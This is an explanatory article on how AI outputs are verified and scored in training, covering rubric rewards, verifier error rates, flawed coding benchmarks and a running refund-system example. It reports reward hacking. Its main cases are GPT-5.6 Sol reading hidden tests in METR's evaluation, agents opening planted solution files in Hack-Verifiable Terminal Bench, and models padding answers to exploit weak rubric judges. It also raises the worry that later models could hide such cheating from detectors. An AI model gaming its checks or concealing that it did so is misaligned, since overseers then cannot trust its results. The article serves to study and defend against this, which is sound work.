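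Rubrics are most useful when the real outcome would take months to observe. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten things a valid plan must contain. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans against the rubric, which the model writing the plans never saw. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan, so even the untrained model could give useful scores. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals.

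The same experts approved 84% of the rubric items, so roughly one item in six was doubtful. Longer plans also satisfied more items by including more material, so Goel and colleagues had to impose a length limit. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study shows that experts prefer them but doesn't show that they lead to better research.

Rubric scores have practical limits too. In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), the average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the training score began to fall after the third pass through the data. The experiment also used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the result. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that each added criterion requires more judging, and that adding up the criteria can give the same score to answers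 that fail in different ways. Their method estimates overall quality from the pattern of passes and failures, and it raised the average score by 1.7 points.

The judge model is another weak point, because it may lack the same knowledge as the model it judges. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a criterion that code "uses the SDK correctly", where an SDK is a kit of ready-made software parts. A judge that doesn't know the correct usage will pass code that is wrong, so the criterion has to spell out what correct usage looks like. (Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without its purpose, which is a form of reward hacking.)

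Teams can still check against exact answers where they exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work by Chen and colleagues in which combining exact checks on closed problems with rubrics on open ones did better than either alone.

### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a general rule about which tasks AI systems will master. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

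| Property | Meaning | Refund decisions judged by auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes, where the policy is clear |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | No, the verdict comes the next day |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Only as many as there are auditors |
| Low noise | The score closely tracks quality | Depends on how well auditors agree |
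| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked by quality | Mostly just right or wrong |

Wei's example of a task with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. A program can immediately check any proposed arrangement and measure how good it is. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best.

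Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that verifiability is the best predictor of whether a neural network can learn a job, because it determines how far the system can practise (quoted in Willison, 2025). To practise, a system needs an environment that it can reset, that allows many attempts, and that scores each attempt automatically. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* links his claim to AI's faster progress in coding and mathematics than in writing or consulting. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would remove this difference, but as of April 2026 it had released nothing of the kind.

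Wei and Karpathy are probably right that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, but nobody has measured how much easier. Measuring this would require a scale for verifiability, another for ease of training, and a set of tasks chosen without regard to either. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to verify. But he acknowledges that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with.

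The prediction about easily verified tasks is also hard to refute, because an unsolved task may be impossible. A good check isn't enough for training either, because even a perfect verifier can't help a model that never succeeds.

Fluent prose is a problem for the law as stated. Language models learned to write clear, grammatical paragraphs in pretraining without an automatic check of which paragraphs were good. The pretraining task, predicting the next fragment of text, is highly verifiable, but training on it made models good at a different task that is hard to verify. A prediction based on the verifiability of writing would have missed this. Karpathy allows for such cases, as he expects tasks without a check to improve through generalisation or imitation, but less dependably.

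In OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, success isn't simply proportional to verifiability either. Its agents did far better at answering technical questions than at writing code for the software that serves its models, although code is usually easier to test than an explanation. The coding jobs may well have been harder in other ways, which is a reason not to predict success from verifiability alone.

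### Is checking easier than doing?

Wei's argument relies on tasks that are easier to check than to do, like sudoku. He acknowledges that others are harder to check. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

A stronger objection is that checking a solution isn't generally easier than finding one. The intuition that checking is easier often comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems but can't quickly find them. These problems belong to a class called NP, which is defined, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check. They therefore can't show that checking is easier in general.

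There are clear counterexamples outside that set. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

One reply is that a customer who orders a program doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can ask for one that obviously stops, or one that comes with a proof that it stops, and reject anything else. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but checking that a large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard unless the maker also supplies the primes.

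This reply is weaker when someone may be trying to deceive the checker, or when the claim is that something is absent. To show that a program has no security flaws, a reviewer has to rule them out everywhere, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders of easy checking answer that a flaw is usually simple to confirm once it's found, so developers can use AI systems to search for flaws and people to confirm them. But fixing every flaw found doesn't show that none are left. It's also hard to know how often checkers are deceived, because people seldom notice a deception that worked.

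The replies are convincing for tasks where an attempt can include the evidence needed to check it, and developers can often design tasks this way. For example, the retailer can require the system to attach the courier's record and the policy clause to each decision, so that an auditor doesn't have to find them. These attachments are much weaker evidence that a customer is honest. An auditor can easily confirm that a customer claimed twice for the same kettle, but the absence of a second claim doesn't prove that the first was true.

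### What verifier errors do

A verifier can reject correct attempts or accept wrong ones. When correct attempts are rare, accepting wrong ones does far more damage. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard tasks and 2% of them are correct. The verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. It accepts 190 of the 200 correct attempts and 196 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so only about 49% of the 386 accepted attempts are correct.

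In general, if a share *p* of attempts is correct, and the check accepts a share *a* of correct attempts and *b* of wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

| Correct attempts | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 2% | 49% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.2% | 91% |
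| 50% | 95% | 2% | 98% |

Ensuring that the check never rejects a correct attempt hardly raises the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Accepting a tenth as many wrong attempts raises it from 49% to 91%. An unreliable check is therefore most harmful when training on the hardest tasks, where about half of the attempts that the algorithm reinforces would be wrong.

When a system is usually right, the same check can reject more correct decisions than wrong ones. The refund system decides 6,000 simple requests a month and gets 120 wrong. If the retailer used the check on these decisions, only two or three wrong ones would be accepted, but 294 of the about 412 rejected would be correct. Staff who reviewed the rejected decisions would spend most of their time confirming that the system was right.

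A second check can reduce wrong acceptances if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If attempts had to pass two independent checks of this quality, about 98% of accepted attempts in the original example would be correct, but the checks would also reject nearly 10% of correct attempts. Two judge models with the same knowledge gaps would give much less protection.

A verifier needs two properties, which computer scientists call completeness and soundness. In lecture slides from MIT, completeness means that an honest party can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no dishonest party, whatever it tries, can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than a small stated probability. Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than the 2% in the example, which is an average over the wrong attempts the model made. Training changes which attempts the model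 makes, so the average can get worse even though the check stays the same.

### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Software tests are among the better checks available, and audits of two well-known benchmarks show how often they go wrong. In SWE-bench, a model must fix code in response to real problem reports from open-source projects. The model passes if its fix satisfies tests from the original human repair and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

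The review missed a great many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix failed if it used any other name.
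- In 18.8%, the tests covered additional work that the description left out. One description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, and the tests checked the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that models struggled with, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still a large share when the best models score around 80%, because most of the remaining failures could come from the tests. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the name of a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

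OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, analyzed partly by Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was that many tests barely checked the requested feature, the opposite of the fault OpenAI had found. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests were copied from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution would fail.

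OpenAI later audited the benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Automated screening flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and classed 200 as broken. In a separate review, with five engineers on each task, the engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

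The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are too lenient or because the models guess or remember what the tests require. The score therefore contains errors in both directions, and adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

OpenAI traces many of the faults to the tests' origins. Developers wrote them after discussions that are not shown to the model, and meant them to confirm one particular change rather than accept every valid solution.

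Bercovich's requirements address the same faults. A sound task has a description that fully states the desired result, a demonstrated solution, and a program that almost always distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones. It also behaves the same on any suitable machine, resembles work that someone is paid to do, and is hard for a good reason. If adding one missing sentence to the description makes a task easy, the model's only difficulty was guessing what that sentence would say.

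He also wants verifiers to check the result rather than the method, so a test shouldn't fail a solution for using a different text editor. He suggests temporarily adding the method and some hints to the instructions to find out whether a verifier accepts only its author's solution. If a capable agent still fails, the verifier is probably at fault. This work is slow, and some Terminal Bench tasks took a reviewer and an author more than 40 hours combined.

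His advice to reject any task with subjective grading suits a benchmark, whose designers can choose tasks freely. A company that needs clear letters to its customers can't reject the task for being subjective to grade, so it has to use a rubric or human judgement to assess clarity.

### A criterion for the refund system

Here is an illustrative criterion for one simple type of request, the parcel that never arrived. The auditor uses the policy in force when the system made its decision, and the order, courier and payment records and customer messages as they stood at that time. A decision is correct only if the answer to each question is yes:

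1. Did the system choose the right action?
   - It should pass the request to a person if a record is missing, or if the courier reports a delivery, to the customer or anyone else, that the customer denies.
   - Otherwise it should approve the refund if the policy's waiting period is over and the retailer hasn't already refunded the item.
   - In all other cases it should refuse.
2. If it approved, does the payment record now show exactly one refund, for the price paid, to the original payment method?
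3. If it refused or passed the request on, is the payment record unchanged?
4. Does the message to the customer match what the system did?

The case of the parcel left with a neighbour now has a definite answer, which is to pass it to a person. The system can't score well by passing on every case, because that is correct only for the cases listed. The criterion doesn't reward politeness, which the retailer can score separately with a rubric so that a polite message never makes up for a wrong payment.

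A bank reversal 60 days later doesn't change the score, since the auditor considers only the information available to the system at the time. The retailer should still count reversals. If many of them come after decisions that auditors marked correct, the policy or the records may be flawed, and training the system to follow the policy more closely won't help.

To test the criterion, the retailer could take 100 past decisions, plant faults in half of them, and give them all to two auditors who work independently. Suppose the auditors disagree on eight, and six of those involve orders where only one of two parcels arrived. The criterion needs a rule for partial deliveries, perhaps that the refund covers only the missing items. Once the retailer adds the rule, auditors have to rescore the earlier decisions about split orders. Otherwise, the error rate could change because of the new rule even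 if the system hasn't changed.

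## When a system meets the criterion but not the goal

The retailer tested its criterion on past decisions, which staff and software had made before any system had learned to pass it. Once a team trains a system on a criterion or keeps only the highest-scoring attempts, the passing attempts are no longer typical and include more cases where the score is wrong. This is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

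A score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Optimising the score makes it diverge from the goal through two mechanisms, selection on noise and exploitation, which do different amounts of damage.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task, and each score equals the attempt's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error both follow bell curves with the same variance. If one standard deviation of quality is the unit, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 4.6 units above the mean.

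Part of that score is luck. If *S* is the score and *Q* the true quality, both measured from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_N^2}\,S$$

where the two variances are those of quality and of the noise. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the best attempt is truly only about 2.3 units above average.

Selection still improves true quality by 2.3 units, which is a large gain, but the team would be wrong to report 4.6. If a new judge with unrelated errors scored the winner, its score would average 2.3. Reducing the noise also helps the team choose better. If the team averages four independent scores for each attempt, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the winner's true quality rises to about 2.9. It would be 3.2 if the scores had no noise.

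### Exploitation

Exploitation is worse, because true quality can fall as the score rises. Suppose one attempt in 200 happens to trigger a fault in the check and gets the highest possible score, regardless of its quality.

| Attempts | Winner's score without the fault | Winner's true quality without the fault | Winner's true quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
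| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The chance that at least one attempt triggers the fault is 5% with 10 attempts and over 99% with 1,000. When one does, the winner is an attempt of average quality. A team that tested its selection method on small batches would see it work and could reasonably expect it to work better on larger ones.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards each attempt that triggers the fault, making the model more likely to repeat that approach. An accident that happened once in 200 attempts can become the model's usual method. Scoring well on a criterion in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

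In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with rubrics, using the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 separate HealthBench questions. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. Then the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%, while the score from Claude fell from its peak of 31.2%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

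If the stronger judge were just stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they wouldn't have fallen while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge is also a model, and its errors might have changed as the answers did, but the state of the late answers makes this unlikely to explain the whole decline.

A judge's error rate before training can badly understate how often it gives wrong credit during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, using a panel of three leading models as the reference. On an untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the stronger judge 4.8%. Over the training runs, which also covered science, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger judge. On medical questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's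 newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even a good judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After training on medical questions with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. They ran each setting once and describe the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline as a correlation.

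### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

An incomplete criterion can also let through poor work even when the system doesn't exploit it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

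All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with 42 minutes per submission across all 15. These are rough guesses from a tiny sample, made by people who didn't maintain the projects.

A larger follow-up from METR (2026), published in March, used actual maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore scores 50%.

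After this adjustment, the models' pass rate was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for their disagreement about human work. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem.

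| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Judged by automatic tests | About 50 minutes |
| Judged by maintainers | About 8 minutes |

Few of the benchmark's problems are very quick or very slow for a person to solve, so these time horizons are rougher estimates than METR's usual ones. METR is more confident that the gap is large than about its exact size.

The results also don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults in style. (Tests that reject good code are a separate problem. METR found one such case among 27 problems it checked, though OpenAI's audit found many among the problems that models failed most.)

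It is unclear from METR's data whether the gap is widening as developers train models on tests. Models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainers' review than under the tests. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no widening.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

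Reward hacking also makes capability hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or found the expected answer in concealed code.

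| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the team counts attempts that cheat. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which four succeed honestly, three fail honestly and three cheat. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the team leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates measures how often the model would have succeeded if it had tried honestly every time.

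METR normally counts cheating as failure. That gives the lowest estimate, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It probably understates capability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates capability, and gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

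All three figures depend on METR detecting the cheating, and the amount of cheating can depend on the wording of the instructions. METR therefore doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

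### Detecting reward hacking with planted shortcuts

People and judge models can look for cheating in the record of an attempt, but both miss cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) instead planted a shortcut and recorded when agents used it. They put the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder that the agent could open. Software logged every access to these files, so detection didn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning.

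Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. Agents accessed the planted files in 359 of the 2,183 runs that finished (16.4%).

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
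| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, since a developer who already knew about a leak would fix it. This warning reduced the combined rate for the four models other than Gemini from 33% to 18%, and more specific warnings reduced it much further. Gemini accessed the files more often after the general warning than without it, so a team can't assume a warning that works on one model will work on another.

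The figures for runs without a warning need careful interpretation because a notice in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't explicitly forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The monitor counts this as a hack, although many employers would regard it as an honest misunderstanding. The rates are also a lower bound on overall reward hacking, because the monitor can detect only the shortcuts that Roth and colleagues planted.

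No single test measures a model's general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran the four models other than Gemini on two other tests of reward hacking. In the first, a model can pass only by satisfying tests that contradict the instructions, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. In the second, the models cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest cheating rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on the contradictory tests.

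Researchers can plant weaknesses in a judge too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they could tell when a model in training began to exploit them.

### What reduces it

Hidden checks prevent a system from simply writing code that produces the tested answers. The agent in METR's 2025 study never saw the tests, and METR found no code of that kind. In several runs, however, the agent found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude them. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows that a hidden test also has to be out of reach. It is safer to run the check on a separate machine after the attempt has ended. (In 2026, some agents under test even reached outside systems, which the section on setting bounds on harm covers.)

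Using several independent criteria makes it less likely that one fault determines the score. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer satisfied only one. Splitting such a criterion in two should therefore help more than adding another similar judge.

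Human auditors should look first at the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* traces much of the over-optimisation in this kind of training to scoring errors among these answers. Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers exploit a fault and get the top scores. An auditor who reads 100 answers at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50, but one who reads the 100 highest-scoring answers sees them all. Auditors still need random samples to estimate the overall error rate and to find faults that don't lead to top scores.

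Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, publicised another method, rubric dropout, in September 2026. A post from Scale Labs calls it a one-line fix with almost no extra cost. Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale, remove a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at the same question face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on some steps. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

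| Questions | Best score, no dropout | Average late in training, no dropout | Average late in training, about 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best on medical questions, and removing 60% gave a slightly worse result than removing none. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, stopping training at the peak would have given a model about ten points better than the late average with dropout. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, which inflates it a little, but probably not by ten points.

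The evidence for smaller gains is weak, because Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once. Their largest gain on medical questions was 3 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. When they ran the same dropout setting again, the model scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing, and at each of the three model sizes, at least one dropout rate improved the science score.

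Some rubrics also repeat the same demand in different words. If three criteria do this and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria as a block, which improved scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8 points again came from the medical setting that they ran twice. In the earlier pair of runs, the block version scored 1.1 points lower.

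A team can also change the criteria during training, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes. This may catch faults that nobody foresaw, but scores from different stages are then no longer comparable, so the team needs a separate audit with fixed criteria.

Stopping early requires some measure of when quality has peaked. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used costs 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure. They show the model the rubric, let it answer, and compare how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training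 judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no useful signal of when to stop training under the weak judge.

### Warning signs and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises while audited quality stays flat or falls | Exploitation or an incomplete criterion | Return to the version with the best audited quality and repair the check before training further |
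| The best attempts score much lower with a new judge | Selection on noise | Average several independent scores and report only the new judge's result |
| Results on visible tests pull ahead of results on hidden ones | The system has fitted the visible tests | Replace the visible tests and vary the cases |
| Answers become longer or more alike | The criteria reward content but don't penalise padding | Limit length and add criteria for errors and irrelevance |
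| The system suddenly solves tasks it always failed | A leaked answer or a faulty check, if not real progress | Read those attempts in full, close any leak and score them again |
| Detected cheating falls after training penalises it | Better behaviour or better concealment | Test with planted shortcuts that played no part in training |

The last sign is the hardest to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had found and reported it. A later model with far fewer detected incidents could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of training.

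### How the refund system could lower disputes

Suppose the retailer trains its system to minimize disputed payments, because banks report these automatically and auditors are expensive. The system can reduce disputes by approving every request, since customers who get refunds have no reason to dispute the payment. If 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests come from people who aren't entitled to a refund (an illustrative figure), the system now makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month, up from 720. Disputes fall to almost zero, but the monthly cost of wrong decisions rises from $57,600 to $80,000. It will rise further as customers learn that every claim succeeds.

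The retailer would see this in the approval rate within days, whereas disputes take 60 days to surface. It should stop using disputes as a reward, go back to the auditors' criterion and keep the dispute count as one warning sign among several. A low count wouldn't prove much even if the approval rate looked normal, because the system could also discourage disputes by writing refusals too confusing for customers to challenge.

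Each month the retailer could submit 50 invented test requests that clearly should be refused under the policy, with matching order and courier records so that the system can't distinguish them from real ones. A system that approves everything would fail all 50. One that wrongly approves 10% of such requests would have only about a 0.5% chance of handling all 50 correctly.

Auditors should also examine more of the undisputed approvals. These decisions score best on the dispute measure, but they will include nearly all of the system's wrong refunds.

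## How fast and how cheaply attempts can be scored

The retailer can get an auditor's verdict on a refund the next day, but disputes take 60 days to surface. The difference affects how fast the system can improve, because training and testing both use up scored attempts. Four quantities determine how many a team can collect:

$$\text{scored attempts} = \frac{\text{parallel copies} \times \text{available time}}{\text{attempt time} + \text{feedback delay}}$$

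Suppose a coding system takes ten minutes per attempt, including tests. Each copy can make 4,320 attempts in 30 days, so a team running 1,000 copies collects 4.32 million scores. If another team runs 100 live trials of a system that plans sales campaigns and has to wait 30 days for the outcomes, it collects 100 scores in the same period.

The formula assumes that each copy waits for its score before starting again. If copies can keep working in the meantime, a long delay needn't reduce the number of attempts, but it still limits how often the team can use the results to change the system. The coding team could do this thousands of times in a month and the sales team once. Running 10,000 campaigns instead of 100 wouldn't let the sales team make changes more often. If all the campaigns relied on the same bad idea, the team would find out only after paying for all of them.

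Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, roughly estimated that a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that training might use 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. A commenter thought this total was 10 to 100 times too low. Even at Redwood's prices, 4.32 million attempts would cost $432,000 to $4.32 million.

### How much an attempt can teach

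A pass-or-fail score carries little information. The usual unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds, each score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is one bit, when half of the attempts succeed. When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the average is about 0.011 bits, because nearly every score is a failure that the team expected. At that rate, the coding team's 4.32 million scores contain at most about 49,000 bits, or six kilobytes. A two-hour attempt yields no more bits than a ten-second one, and its score doesn't reveal which of its hundreds of actions made the difference.

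Rare success also causes a problem for training methods that compare each attempt's score with its group's average, because a group with identical scores gives no signal. In a group of 16 attempts with a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so about 85% of groups give no signal.

| Success rate | Bits per score | Groups of 16 that give a signal |
|---|---|---|
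| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 15% |

Larger groups of attempts help, but at a 1% success rate it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Tasks the model nearly always completes are as uninformative as tasks it nearly always fails.

Developers have several ways to get more from each attempt. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of a task's ten stages, and any failure ends the attempt, it completes the task once in 1,024 attempts on average.

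With graded difficulty, the team starts with tasks of one or two stages, which the model completes 50% or 25% of the time, and adds stages as the model improves. The team needs a steady supply of new tasks, since old ones stop giving a signal once the model has mastered them. The success rate can also be misleading. A model that guesses on four-option questions succeeds 25% of the time, which looks like a useful level of difficulty but reflects only luck. Finally, a model that has practised only on three-stage tasks has no experience of the problems that arise in stage nine of a longer task.

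Partial credit scores the final result on a scale rather than as a pass or fail. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to look for arrangements of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting the touching pairs would have, because the score improved as an arrangement got closer to a solution. But a system can settle on results that earn most of the credit and are worthless, such as a payment program that meets nine of its ten requirements but may still pay the wrong person.

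The team can also score intermediate steps. If a check records how many of the ten stages an attempt completed, the score carries about two bits of information instead of 0.011, and it shows where the attempt failed. But each added check can be wrong, and a system can learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of finishing the task. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may take a pawn and lose the game. Step scores also penalise good solutions that take a route the designers didn't expect.

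### Whether attempts can be replayed

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. He thinks models need this because they learn so little from each attempt during training.

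Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites through the screen. It is easy to check whether an item was ordered or a tax return submitted, yet he sees much slower progress here than in coding. A developer can give 1,000 coding agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block 1,000 agents sent through its checkout. He accepts that there are other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data.
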